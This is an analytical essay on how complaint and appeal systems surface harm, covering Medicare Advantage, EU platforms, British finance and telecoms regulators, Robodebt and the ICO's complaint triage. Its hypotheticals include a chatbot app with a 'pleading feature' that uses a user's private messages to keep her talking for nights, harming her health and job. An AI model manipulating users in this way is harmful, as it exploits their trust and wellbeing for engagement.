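Medicare Advantage insurers issued 4.1 million refusals in 2024. A case counts as valid here if the insurer would change its decision on appeal. People appealed about 471,500 refusals, and about 380,500 of those proved valid. Nobody knows how many of the other 3.63 million were valid. Based on these data alone, valid cases could make up anywhere from 9% of all refusals, if appeals caught every valid case, to 98%, if every refusal that wasn't appealed was valid.

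| Share of unappealed refusals that were valid | Valid cases lost | Lost cases for each one an appeal put right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 181,000 | 0.5 |
| 10.5% | 381,000 | 1 |
| 40% | 1.45 million | 3.8 |
| 80.7% | 2.93 million | 7.7 |
| 100% | 3.63 million | 9.5 |

If people with strong cases appeal more, those who didn't appeal are no more likely to have had a valid case than those who did. That means at most 80.7% of those who didn't appeal had a valid case, which lowers the upper limit for all refusals from 98% to 81%. The range is still very wide. As the row for 10.5% shows, if more than about one in ten of the people who didn't appeal had a valid case, the system lost more valid cases than it corrected. For British finance the equivalent figure is only about 4%, because so few people reach the ombudsman and it finds for a smaller share of them.

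Some evidence suggests that the true share is above one in ten. Between 2019 and 2024, the proportion of Medicare Advantage refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%. If people had appealed only the strongest cases in 2019, the extra appeals should have been weaker. If those extra appeals had succeeded 30% of the time and the rest 81%, the overall success rate in 2024 would have been about 63%, but the actual rate stayed above 80% in every year. The extra appeals therefore seem to have been about as strong as the rest.

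The pattern is similar on platforms. In the second half of 2024, users challenged 16 million removals by TikTok and Meta, and 35% of the challenges succeeded, according to a Commission spokesperson cited by PPC Land. A year later, users made about 31 million complaints about TikTok, Facebook and Instagram, and about 41% succeeded. The two counts may not cover exactly the same kinds of decision, but there is no sign that the extra complaints were less justified.

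One limit of this evidence is that the refusals themselves changed over the five years, partly because new federal rules in 2023 restricted the criteria insurers could use. Another is that the trend among the 11.5% of refusals that are appealed is weak evidence about people who would never appeal. Still, fewer than one in ten of the unappealed cases would be valid only if the quality of cases fell very sharply just past the point where people now stop appealing. It seems more likely than not that Medicare Advantage loses more valid cases than it corrects.

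To estimate much more precisely how many valid cases are lost, a regulator could have independent doctors review a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. A sample of 400 would give the share of valid cases to within about five percentage points.

Overturn rates also depend on who does the reviewing. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Insurers on HealthCare.gov face an independent review only if the customer asks for one. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 large insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid (the programme for people on low incomes) and 43% on HealthCare.gov. The inspector general has suggested that automatic review makes insurers look harder at their first decision. If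 so, the lower rate on HealthCare.gov partly reflects insurers that can afford to be stubborn, and doesn't show that their refusals were sounder. (The 67% isn't a fall from the 80.7% of 2024, because KFF took the newer figures from the largest insurers' websites and calculated them differently.)

Reversals can also have innocent causes. KFF points out that a doctor may have left a document out of the first request and sent it with the appeal. The patient still waited longer for care, but the insurer's first decision may have been correct given the documents it had.

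The clothing retailer Shein reversed its original decision in 93.5% of the complaints it decided, and YouTube did so in 9.6%. YouTube may make better decisions initially, receive more hopeless complaints, or be less willing to admit mistakes. The published rates are consistent with all three explanations, so a regulator that ranked platforms by reversal rate could punish those that correct their mistakes.

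### Whether the serious cases get through

In finance, serious complaints seem to reach the ombudsman fairly well. Of the 32,900 current account complaints it received in 2025/26, 18,900 were about fraud and scams, which can cost people their savings. The FCA counts complaints to firms by product and doesn't separate out fraud, so its totals don't show what share of fraud complaints reach the ombudsman. But fraud almost certainly makes up a smaller share of complaints to firms than of complaints to the ombudsman.

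Evidence from American health insurance is mixed on whether the serious complaints get through. People appealed 18% of refusals for nursing facilities, compared with 11.5% of all Medicare Advantage refusals, which fits the idea that they fight harder when more is at stake. But the pattern is different in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself. In 2022, according to KFF, people appealed 19.6% of refusals for certain ambulance journeys and won 26.3% of those appeals. They appealed only 1.5% of refusals for certain medical equipment, including powered wheelchairs and artificial legs, but won 63.9% of those appeals. The group that won more often was less likely to appeal, the opposite of what one would expect if strong cases always came forward.

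The inspector general also found that insurers refused 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people already living in nursing homes, compared with 11% from everyone else. The nursing home residents are likely to be among the frailest patients in the system. The report's summary doesn't include how often they appealed, which is the figure most needed to judge whether the appeal process protects the people who depend on it.

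Serious cases fare worst at the outside bodies that review platforms' decisions. People who lose an account can also lose income, friends and years of photographs. Users have sent Appeals Centre Europe more than 14,000 requests to review account suspensions, and over 5,000 fell within its scope. By March 2026 it had received the content and reached a decision on the merits in fewer than 150 of those 5,000. By comparison, it could review more than 2,100 of the nearly 5,000 disputes about harmful posts that platforms had left up.

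As a result, suspensions make up 44% of the eligible disputes but only about 5% of the reviewed ones. An official who read only the reviewed cases would conclude that hate speech was the main problem and suspensions a minor one. This can happen without anyone lying, because platforms say in some cases that they can't find the content, and in others they send the user's profile text, which the centre can't use.

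### Deadlines

The best evidence on waiting times comes from telecoms. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, used to let customers go to an outside dispute scheme eight weeks after complaining to their provider, or earlier if the two sides reached deadlock. It asked the biggest companies how long they took to handle complaints between January 2022 and January 2024. Ofcom (2025) reports that they resolved 79% in less than a week and 94% within six weeks, which left about 700,000 customers with a complaint still open at six weeks. The companies resolved or referred only about 19% of those complaints in the next two weeks, so around 567,000 people waited the extra two weeks without a resolution or referral.

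Ofcom therefore cut the limit to six weeks from 8 April 2026 (*Quicker complaints resolution and more money in your pocket*, 2026). It had last shortened the limit in 2009, from twelve weeks to eight. In a later review it kept the eight weeks, partly because it lacked the evidence to justify a change.

The method is simple enough for other regulators to copy, since it only involves checking whether firms answer any complaints in the last part of the waiting period. The FCA's published figures aren't detailed enough for this. Firms closed 44.8% of complaints within three days, 49.7% between then and eight weeks, and 5.6% (about 95,700 in the half-year) after eight weeks, but the figures don't separate out the complaints closed in weeks seven and eight. If the FCA published that number, it would be much easier to judge whether the eight-week limit in finance is too long.

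Ofcom's figures don't show how many people gave up while waiting. Ofcom's *Review of ADR in the telecoms sector* (2025) also drew on two commissioned studies, one that followed 77 consumers through the dispute process and one that examined 202 case files. Both covered only people who had reached the outside schemes, so neither provides evidence about those who never did. The case for the shorter limit is that the extra fortnight was mostly wasted, which is reason enough for a customer whose broadband has failed. It is still unknown whether shorter limits also bring in people who would otherwise have dropped out.

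### Ignorance of the next tier

Many people don't know that a higher tier exists. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, 51% were unsure and 9% thought they had no such right. Among people with HealthCare.gov and similar plans, 34% knew they had this right, compared with 58% of people on Medicare. Only one in ten respondents who had a problem with their insurance in the past year had filed a formal appeal.

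Telling everyone about their right to an independent review would help, but perhaps less than campaigners hope. About 4% of HealthCare.gov customers who lost their first appeal went on to an independent reviewer. If only 34% of them knew they could, about 12% of those who knew did so. Informing the rest might then triple the number of cases, but 88% of people who lost a first appeal would still stop there. The real gain would probably be smaller, because people who have already been through one appeal are more likely than average to know about the next.

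Platforms in the EU have to tell users about dispute settlement bodies. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, complains that they do it badly, and its first report called the bodies "Europe's best-kept-secret", according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. The centre received only eight eligible disputes about Pinterest in about seven months, and has suggested ways the company could make the option clearer. TikTok told a network of these bodies that it expected to improve its notices by the end of 2025, but then didn't answer a follow-up letter.

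The centre has an interest in more cases, because platforms pay for them. But the number of eligible disputes it received each month grew ninefold between April 2025 and March 2026. Some of that growth came from the centre starting to cover Instagram and account suspensions, and some from campaign groups filing in bulk. Even so, growth that fast suggests that many people already had complaints but nowhere to take them.

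### Effort and discouragement

Some people take their complaint to the right body and still have it rejected. Appeals Centre Europe turned away nearly half the disputes it received, and User Rights declared 4,281 of its 8,749 cases inadmissible. Around half of those fell outside the scope of the Act's dispute rules. For example, if a hacker takes over a person's account, the platform may never have made a decision she can challenge. Appeals Centre Europe has also chosen to offer its forms in only seven languages, so a Greek or Romanian speaker has to describe the problem in a foreign one.

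Platforms can also penalise people for complaining too much. In the second half of 2025, very large platforms imposed 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", 1.52 million of them on YouTube. Suspension may be a fair response to junk complaints, but YouTube rejects about nine complaints in ten, and a user who has had several rejected may decide not to risk another.

In British finance, a new charge appears to have removed weak cases without deterring individuals. Since April 2025, claims management companies and other professional representatives have had to pay £250 for each case they bring to the ombudsman beyond their first ten in a year. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) reports that cases brought by representatives of all kinds, including friends and family, fell from 30,800 in April to June 2025 to 5,500 in the same months of 2026. Cases that consumers brought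 themselves rose from about 37,200 to 48,100 over the same period. The share of complaints that people withdrew or abandoned fell from 35% in 2024/25 to 18% in 2025/26, which the service attributes partly to more careful representatives.

The comparison is imperfect because a wave of complaints about car finance commission was fading at the same time. Some people who would have used a representative may have given up, and they wouldn't appear in these figures. But the rise in direct complaints is a good sign, and suggests that charging bulk filers does less harm than adding steps for everybody.

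Medicare Advantage insurers must forward every appeal they reject to an independent reviewer, so patients who are too ill or too tired to continue still get a review. Reviewers received roughly 91,000 cases this way in 2024, compared with about 5,900 that HealthCare.gov customers filed themselves. Reviewers have to spend time on cases that patients may no longer care about, which would be hard to sustain for the platforms' 27.6 million rejected complaints. Automatic forwarding also misses the 88.5% of refusals that nobody appealed.

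### Vulnerable people

The Financial Ombudsman Service recorded 25% of its complainants as vulnerable in 2025/26, up from 10% the year before. Some of the increase comes from training staff to recognise vulnerability, so it doesn't show that more vulnerable people are reaching the ombudsman. The FCA's published totals don't include how many vulnerable people complained to firms, so we can't tell whether they drop out more often than others.

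Ofcom found the same gap when it asked the telecoms companies and the dispute schemes for data on different groups of consumers. Neither had it. As long as firms don't record who complains to them, a fall in the number of vulnerable people reaching an ombudsman could mean that firms are treating them better or that more of them are giving up.

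## Whether regulators learn of problems that firms settle themselves

When a firm settles a complaint, the customer has little reason to tell anyone else about it. In British finance, around 29 in 30 complaints end at the firm. The regulator can still learn about them if firms have to report their complaints in bulk, and the view that complaints should go to the firm first is much easier to defend where this is required.

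### Complaints returns

British financial firms regularly send the FCA a complaints return giving the number of complaints they received, the products concerned and the outcomes. It covers complaints the firm settled at once as well as those it rejected. If Mara's country required the same of chatbot companies, the regulator in the example at the start would learn of all 1,000 complaints made to the company, not only the 100 that people brought to the regulator themselves.

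The return would come late, though, because a firm can't file one for January to June before 1 July, the day Mara's complaint reached an official. Returns therefore give regulators complaint counts they would otherwise miss, but do little to reduce the delay.

The rules in the FCA's *Improving the Complaints Reporting process* (2025) replace five returns with one, starting with complaints from the first half of 2027. Every firm will report twice a year. Companies in the same group will have to report separately, so the FCA can see when one has many complaints and the others have none. The FCA will publish the figures of each firm that reports 500 or more complaints.

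Firms will also have to count complaints from customers they have identified as vulnerable, and complaints about their own failure to respond to a customer's vulnerability. The FCA should eventually be able to tell from these numbers whether vulnerable people drop out between the firm and the ombudsman more often than others, but outsiders won't be able to because the FCA won't publish them.

The main weakness is that the firm classifies its own complaints. It has to choose the category that best fits the main cause, and Owen's insurer might in good faith choose a disputed claim. Twenty complaints about shadows would then be recorded as ordinary disputes. The return can show that home insurance complaints have doubled, but an official still has to ask why. The new categories are meant to reduce the use of "Other", where a new kind of problem could easily go unnoticed.

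### Looking for causes and raising the alarm

Firms are supposed to look for the causes of complaints themselves. Under FCA guidance, a firm that identifies a recurring or systemic problem should remedy the harm where that is reasonable, and this can include customers who never complained. According to the law firm TLT, an FCA review found that most of the firms it sampled had a written method for analysing causes. It was less clear that they acted on what they found, so a firm could meet much of this duty on paper without fixing the fault. Many firms that made changes didn't record the effect.

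Since June 2026, FCA guidance has also been clearer about when a firm should report an emerging problem. According to ABCUL, a trade body for credit unions, the triggers include a problem that may affect more than 40% of a product, cost customers more than £10,000 each, lead to a redress bill above £10 million or half the firm's annual revenue, or cause a significant spike in complaints.

Suppose a large insurer's software underpays 2,000 of its 100,000 customers by £300 each. That is 2% of customers and £600,000 in total, so only the last trigger, a spike in complaints, could apply. If only 50 of the 2,000 notice and complain, there may be no spike. The triggers are better suited to a few large losses than to the many small ones that a slightly faulty automated system tends to cause.

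The FCA's other source of warnings is the ombudsman, which already has a legal duty to cooperate with it. The two use a joint framework to identify problems that could affect the wider industry. Under the Financial Services and Markets Bill, the ombudsman would have to refer any issue it thought might have wider implications, even if only one complaint raised it, and the FCA would have to assess the issue. HM Treasury plans to give the FCA 30 days to reply, though for a complicated issue the reply may only say that it is investigating. Meanwhile, according to Simmons & Simmons, the FCA could tell the ombudsman not to decide the complaint. The person who complained might then wait longer for an answer.

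The ombudsman can refer only the complaints that reach it, so this duty does not help regulators learn of problems that firms settle completely. It works best for complaints that firms wrongly reject, because a firm's return records its own verdict, so a wrongly rejected complaint looks unfounded.

In car finance, for example, the ombudsman's decisions exposed a widespread problem. Some lenders let car dealers earn more commission by raising a customer's interest rate. The FCA banned this in 2021, but lenders kept rejecting most complaints about older loans. In January 2024 the ombudsman published two decisions in customers' favour. Within days the FCA paused the deadline for answering such complaints and began investigating whether lenders owed compensation across the market. The FCA already knew about the practice, so it mainly learned from the decisions that the rejected complaints had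 merit.

The system was much slower with payment protection insurance, which was meant to cover loan repayments if the borrower fell ill or lost a job. Banks sold it to many people who could never have claimed on it. The charity Citizens Advice made a formal complaint to the competition authorities in 2005. In July 2008 the ombudsman asked the FCA's predecessor to deal with what it saw as widespread failings, but the new rules on handling these complaints came only in December 2010. Firms eventually paid out about £38 billion. The regulator had the information early but acted slowly, so a 30-day limit on its first reply might not have changed much.

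### Data protection and platforms

Britain's data protection rules have no equivalent of the complaints return. Since 19 June 2026, organisations that handle personal data have had to run a complaints process, but they don't have to tell the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) how many complaints they receive. Ministers may require this later. For now the ICO only suggests that organisations keep a record.

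Suppose a supermarket's face recognition system wrongly identifies 400 shoppers as thieves. All 400 complain, and each time the supermarket apologises and deletes the picture. If five of them also write to the ICO, it could look for a pattern among those cases, but nobody has to tell it about the other 395. Unlike in finance, the law lets people go to the ICO at any point, but a shopper who has just received an apology probably won't bother.

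Online platforms in the EU must publish how many complaints they receive, the grounds for them, how long they take to decide and how often they reverse their decisions. These reports count decisions and contain little about harm. If Lena, the potter, gets her account back after three weeks, the reports count one complaint and one reversal, the same as for someone whose holiday photograph disappeared for an hour. The dieting videos that the platform shows her son aren't counted, because there is no decision to appeal. The largest platforms must separately assess the risks they pose to people's wellbeing, but they write those assessments themselves and decide how much weight to give complaints.

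### How Robodebt worked

In British finance the main worry is that too few cases reach an independent body, but Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that such a body can rule against an unlawful automated system in hundreds of cases without stopping it. The government used the scheme from 2015 to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. It wrongly took more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), and several people killed themselves while it was pursuing them for false debts.

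Benefits in Australia depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The tax office knew only what employers had paid people over longer periods, usually a year. The system spread that pay evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person had to explain the difference. If they didn't reply, or the department didn't accept the explanation, it assumed it had overpaid them and demanded the money back.

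Suppose Jess earned A$13,000 in a job that lasted ten fortnights, then claimed benefits for the other 16 fortnights of the year. She correctly reported no income while on benefits, so she owes nothing. But dividing A$13,000 by 26 gives A$500 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$8,000. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (a simplified rule), the system calculates an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$3,200. The department also added a 10% recovery fee, bringing the total to A$3,520.

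Before Robodebt, staff checked pay records before raising a debt, and only 7% of mismatches led to one, according to Carney's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018). Robodebt left the checking to the people accused. Some debts went back to 2010, and many people couldn't get old payslips because their employers had closed or wouldn't help. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of people didn't respond when the department tried to contact them, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's summary of the later inquiry.

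In December 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law. The Department of Human Services, which made the payments, went ahead anyway. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 didn't mention averaging.

### What the tribunal decided

Someone who disputed a debt first had to ask the department to review it, and could then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body with two tiers. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Justice Kyrou, 2024) explains how the tiers differed. The first heard cases in private, normally with only the applicant present, and didn't publish its decisions. Either side could then ask the second tier for a fresh review. Both sides had to appear at that review, and the tribunal usually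 published the result.

Between 2016 and 2022 the first tier made 431 decisions that questioned the legal basis for averaging and about 114 that accepted it, so nearly four in five went against the department's method. But the tier made only about one decision for every 700 people from whom the government wrongly took money.

Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, made one of the most important decisions on 8 March 2017. He had asked the department specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. It did not attend, and its written reply left two of the questions unanswered. Carney held that an average can't show what a person earned in a particular fortnight, so it can't establish a debt. He told the department to recalculate from actual pay records.

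The department's lawyers concluded that they had no grounds to challenge Carney's decision. The department neither accepted that Carney was right nor appealed, which could have led to a public ruling. It went on averaging other people's income. When its lawyers considered another adverse decision in May 2018, one of them recommended against a challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

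The department argued that it could carry on because some tribunal members accepted averaging. But it hadn't told those members about the decisions that rejected averaging, or that it had chosen not to appeal them. If it had, the disagreement it relied on might have been much smaller.

The people affected couldn't easily get a higher ruling either. A person who won at the first tier had nothing left to appeal. Under the exhaustion rule, lawyers looking for a test case needed someone who had gone through the earlier steps and lost. Carney writes that such cases were hard to find because the tribunal upheld so few of the challenged debts.

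Officials also used the volume of cases as an excuse. According to The New Daily, the manager responsible for appeals told the inquiry that a branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person. The manager admitted not having read Carney's decisions. Even if most of the staff had other work, the branch could clearly have read the decisions that rejected averaging.

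### How the departments misled the Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the Australian government, could start an investigation without waiting for a complaint, a power some British ombudsmen lack. The office began such an investigation in January 2017. When it asked the Department of Social Services about the legal basis for averaging, officials first withheld the 2014 advice, then sent it with a false explanation that the scheme had changed since.

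The Ombudsman's office sent out its draft report on 10 March 2017, two days after Carney's decision. It seems not to have known about the tribunal's rulings. The final report, in April, relied heavily on the department head's assurance that Robodebt was lawful. The investigation could have stopped the scheme, but both departments instead cited the report to defend it.

Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found in *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) that an official had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It made the same finding about a second official, who had misled colleagues preparing the 2015 proposal, and cleared four other people. It didn't refer either official for prosecution, because key admissions they made to the investigation couldn't be used in a criminal trial.

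The scheme ended because of court cases. In November 2019, 32 months after Carney's decision, the government conceded a Federal Court case and stopped raising debts from averages alone. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled all the debts based on averaging.

### What the Royal Commission found

In July 2023, a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, found that averaging didn't follow the law and often produced wrong results. It also found that the department was able to continue an unlawful scheme because the tribunal's adverse decisions weren't published and the department didn't tell anyone about them. It criticised the Ombudsman's office for not examining whether the scheme was legal and for not getting its own legal advice.

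The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing first-tier decisions that raise significant points of law or policy, and bringing important ones to the attention of department heads. It also recommended that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations. For automated decisions generally, it recommended a clear route to review, a plain explanation of how the system works, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can check them. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, in full or in principle.

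A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. Its president must tell ministers and the relevant agencies about systemic problems in its cases, and must publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law. The president can also send an important case to a senior panel, where the department has to take part. Kyrou, who was president of the old tribunal when he described these changes, thinks they would have exposed the flaw by about March 2017.

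### Whether publication would have been enough

Robodebt partly supports the view that an independent tier informs overseers only if its findings circulate. Many people who received a debt letter assumed that the government must be right, and Carney argues that they would have been more likely to question the debt if they had known how often the tribunal disagreed. If the tribunal's reasoning had been published, lawyers could have built on it, and 431 decisions would have been harder for the Ombudsman to overlook than one department's assurance.

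But the legal argument did become public, and the scheme continued. In July 2017 Peter Hanks, a leading barrister, argued at a conference that the scheme had no proper legal basis. A government lawyer emailed a summary from the conference, and the head of the Department of Human Services received a version that evening. She took no further action. Carney published his own criticism in April 2018. It strengthened the doubts of an official at the Department of Social Services, which eventually asked an outside law firm for advice. The firm sent a draft in August 2018, and the government kept averaging for another 15 months.

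A barrister's paper carries less weight than a tribunal's ruling, so this doesn't show that publishing the decisions would have failed. It does show that telling the responsible department was not enough, since the department was a party to every case and had received all 431 decisions. Findings have to reach someone who can stop the system and has no stake in keeping it. By that test, the new tribunal's duty to tell ministers is weaker than its duty to publish, because a minister may have promised the savings that the unlawful system was supposed to produce.

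The British ombudsman does better here than the old Australian tribunal. It publishes its final decisions, and HM Treasury intends to keep this practice for now, although it stresses that the decisions don't set precedents. The FCA, which receives the warnings, is also separate from the firms. But most cases end with an investigator's informal view, which the ombudsman doesn't publish. The Treasury also wants the FCA and the ombudsman to publish regular reports on particular types of complaint, which could cover some of what the individual decisions leave out.

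### Private settlements

A firm or department that expects to lose can also settle with the complainant before a ruling. In early 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged a Robodebt in the Federal Court of Australia, and the department wiped the debt before a judge could decide whether averaging was lawful. A second case, brought by Deanna Amato, led to the government's concession that November.

The same thing could happen under the new Australian rules. Kyrou accepts that a department could avoid a ruling from the senior panel by offering the applicant a good settlement, but says the president could still warn ministers and refer the problem to an advisory council, which reports to Parliament. That is a reasonable safeguard, but it depends on the president spotting the problem before the case settles.

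Confidentiality terms make this worse because they also stop the complainant from telling others. Suppose the chatbot company pays Mara £2,000 on condition that she doesn't discuss the pleading feature. She might reasonably accept, and the next user with the same problem would have no post from her to help them recognise it. It is hard to know how often this happens because the people involved have agreed to keep it confidential.

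Bulk reporting gets round much of the secrecy because a private agreement with Mara can't remove the company's duty to report. The regulator would still receive her complaint as part of a count. But if the company reported only totals, five users who had been in hospital and signed settlements would look the same as five who got a month's subscription back. To tell them apart, the regulator would need to know what had happened to each user and how much the company paid them.

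## How the British data protection regulator coped with rising complaints

Supporters of the firm-first view expect a flood of complaints to leave officials too little time to find the serious ones, while supporters of direct access expect a competent regulator to sort them. Britain has come close to testing these predictions. Complaints to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), its data protection regulator, nearly doubled in a year. During the surge, both the law on complaints and the ICO's way of choosing which ones to look into changed.

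### The surge

In the year to March 2026 the ICO received 76,743 data protection complaints, according to its *Performance overview*. It answered 27.4% within 90 days, as Local Government Lawyer reports, against a target of 80%. The earlier figures below come from the ICO's draft impact assessment, *Data protection complaint handling approach* (2025), and the latest count of open cases comes from its *Performance and Impact Report Q4 2025/26*.

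| Year to March | Complaints received | Answered within 90 days | Open cases at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 39,721 | 84.8% | 9,168 |
| 2025 | 42,315 | 30.0% | 15,810 |
| 2026 | 76,743 | 27.4% | 31,321 |

The ICO's delays don't track the rise in complaints very well. The share of complaints answered on time fell sharply in 2024/25, when complaints rose by only 6.5% and the ICO couldn't fill its vacancies. In 2025/26 complaints rose by 81% and the share barely changed. The figures for open cases imply that staff closed about 36,000 complaints in 2024/25 and 61,000 in 2025/26. The ICO's whole workforce grew by only about 4%, so it must have become more efficient, moved people from other work or spent less time on each complaint, but the figures can't show which.

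The delays did more damage than necessary because the ICO handled most complaints in the order they arrived. In August 2025 it had no triage team and no consistent criteria for spotting serious cases, and an answer took about 26 weeks on average. If a hospital's AI transcription tool had sent patients' notes to the wrong people that October, a complaint about it might not have been answered until April. Unless someone happened to flag it, it would have waited behind thousands of complaints about late replies to requests for data.

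The ICO had forecast at most 55,000 complaints for 2025/26 but received 40% more. It received 22,680 between January and March 2026, the most in any quarter and almost double the 12,001 of a year earlier. The average open case was 124 days old. The ICO had aimed to be back on target by then, according to Decision Marketing's *Complaints to the ICO soar as performance takes a hit*.

The ICO appears to have published no later quarterly figures. In August it warned of a growing backlog and said it lacked the resources for "unprecedented" demand, according to Civil Service World's *ICO warns of growing backlog and insufficient funds* (2026). That warning may partly concern freedom of information complaints, which the ICO also handles and which rose by 45% in 2025/26. The ICO ended that year with a surplus of £5.5 million, mostly because it received more income than it had budgeted for. The surplus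 suggests that money wasn't the only limit, but it doesn't refute the claim about resources, because unexpected income is hard to turn into trained staff within the year.

### Is AI writing the complaints?

In August 2025 the ICO attributed the increase in complaints to people becoming more aware of their data rights, but its own surveys give this little support. Public awareness of those rights rose from 14% in 2023/24 to 16% in 2024/25, then stayed at 16% in the year when complaints rose by 81%.

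AI tools are a plausible cause of the rise in complaints. Someone who would once have given up at a blank form can now ask a chatbot to write the complaint and cite the law. The most direct evidence comes from Ireland, where the Data Protection Commission has reported a surge in complaints as people use AI to compile them. According to the Irish Examiner's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*, some people submit the complaint with their question to the chatbot, or its follow-up replies, still pasted in. This proves that AI wrote some complaints, but nobody can work out the total from it because more careful users remove that text.

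The British evidence is less direct. The ICO has said that public authorities are receiving more freedom of information requests written with AI, some of which misquote the law. Civil Service World's *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests* reports that requests to the government bodies the Cabinet Office monitors rose by about 14% in 2025, to a record 94,526. The ICO answered 11% fewer phone calls in 2025/26 and handled 16% fewer live chats. These falls could mean that people are asking chatbots for help instead of the ICO, though other changes could also explain them.

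The surge may also be due to organisations breaking the law more often. The number of data breaches they reported to the ICO rose by 40% in 2025/26. The law firm Mishcon de Reya asked the regulator for any analysis it has done of such causes in *Proposed Claim for Judicial Review* (2026), a letter threatening to take the ICO to court. The firm was acting for Jim Killock, who runs the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign.

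The cause of the rise matters because AI could make complaints either more or less useful as warnings. If it helps harmed people write complaints, a larger share of them will complain, which is what a regulator should want. If it mostly produces long letters about trivial matters, officials have to read more to learn the same amount. A complaint that misquotes the law may still describe a real harm accurately, so AI-written text is a poor reason to discard it. AI could also help officials read complaints, but *Generative complaints*, which covers several British ombudsmen as well as the ICO, raises serious doubts about whether automated decisions would be accurate and whether the public would accept them.

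The ICO hasn't said how many of the complaints it receives are about AI. In 2023 it refused a request for information about the AI complaints it had handled since 2019 (*IC-262475-D6K9*, 2023). In June 2026 it told someone else that it held no internal guidance in force since August 2025 on handling complaints about AI or chatbots (*IC-511312-J7Y3*, 2026).

### What section 164A requires

Since 19 June 2026, people have had a right to complain to any organisation that they think has mishandled their personal data. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* created this right by adding section 164A to the Data Protection Act 2018. Organisations must make complaining easy, for example with an online form, and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. They must then make appropriate enquiries and tell the complainant the outcome "without undue delay".

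Suppose a recruitment firm's software rejects Priya, and on 1 July she asks the firm for the data it holds on her. The firm has a month to reply but doesn't. She complains to the firm on 3 August, and it must acknowledge the complaint by 1 September. The law sets no deadline for telling her the outcome.

Law firms disagree about whether Priya has to complain to the organisation before going to the ICO. Lewis Silkin's *Handling data protection complaints under the DUAA* (2026) describes this as a requirement, and Mills & Reeve reads the law the same way. Linklaters' *UK updates to privacy notices* concludes that people don't have to use the new procedure.

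Linklaters is right about the text. Section 164A provides that a person "may" complain to the organisation, and nothing in the 2025 Act makes this a condition of complaining to the ICO. The Act deletes Article 77 from the British version of the GDPR, which may have added to the confusion, but section 165 of the 2018 Act still gives people the right to complain to the ICO.

The ICO's own policy matters more in practice than the statute. In guidance published in February, the ICO (2026) told organisations that in most cases it will ask people to complain to them first. LexisNexis' *Data protection complaints* describes the same practice before the Act, when organisations had no duty to deal with the complaints. Britain has therefore changed less than it seems. The ICO still sends most people back to the organisation, but the organisation must now reply.

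The weakness is that the recruitment firm has no fixed deadline for answering Priya's complaint. A bank customer can go to the ombudsman after eight weeks. If the firm acknowledges Priya's complaint on time and then stops responding, she has to judge when the delay has become "undue", and the ICO may disagree.

Nobody yet knows whether the new duty will reduce the ICO's workload. In June 2026 a minister said that it would if organisations dealt with complaints effectively, according to Parallel Parliament's *Information Commissioner’s Office*. But the ICO expects a significant increase in complaints from people dissatisfied with organisations' responses, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *ICO updates data protection complaints framework*. Both outcomes are plausible, because a good reply can settle a dispute before it reaches the ICO, but a complainant who gets a bad reply has something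 in writing to send to the regulator.

### Triage by harm

In February 2026 the ICO began sorting complaints by importance. The ICO's *Data protection framework* sets out reasons for looking at a complaint in more detail:

- The problem has caused, or is likely to cause, someone a high level of harm.
- It significantly affects anyone, including children and others who need extra support.
- It has a significant effect on a substantial number of people.
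- Looking into it could significantly improve what the organisation does.
- People have no choice about giving the organisation their data.
- It concerns one of the ICO's strategic priorities, or enquiries would be in the public interest, for example because the issue is new.

The ICO is less likely to look further if it already knows about the problem and someone is addressing it, or if the organisation has complied with the law, fixed the problem or started to respond adequately. When the ICO decides to look further, a case officer weighs the facts and can question both sides. If it doesn't, it may record the complaint "for information purposes" and contact only the complainant.

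The ICO's scale of harm has three levels, and Mishcon de Reya's letter reproduces its examples.

| Level | What it means | The ICO's example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Annoyance or mild distress, usually brief | An employer answers a data request two days late, leaves out a document, then apologises and supplies it |
| Moderate | Greater and usually longer than low harm, or serious but short | An organisation wrongly tells a possible employer that someone has a criminal conviction, and corrects it within a month |
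| High | Substantial and continuing | A school emails a child's medical details to all the parents |

Triage is clearly better than handling complaints in order of arrival. A complaint about the hospital's transcription tool would now count as high harm, and an official could act on it without first clearing the late data requests. This is the best evidence that a regulator can cope with direct access by sorting complaints. But the ICO accepts in *The overall approach* that even some high-harm complaints may have to wait or go through further triage in busy periods.

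The scale works less well for early warnings. Suppose Mara's app were in Britain and a user complained on 5 March that it had used her private messages to keep her talking for four nights running. She is tired and annoyed, so this looks like low harm. If she waited until June, when she had lost her job, the same complaint would probably count as high harm. Mishcon de Reya raises this as a problem of fairness to people who complain promptly. It matters just as much for early warning, because the March complaint could have helped thousands of other users. The criteria cover "likely" harm, so an alert official could pick out the March complaint, but would have to foresee the job loss from one short form.

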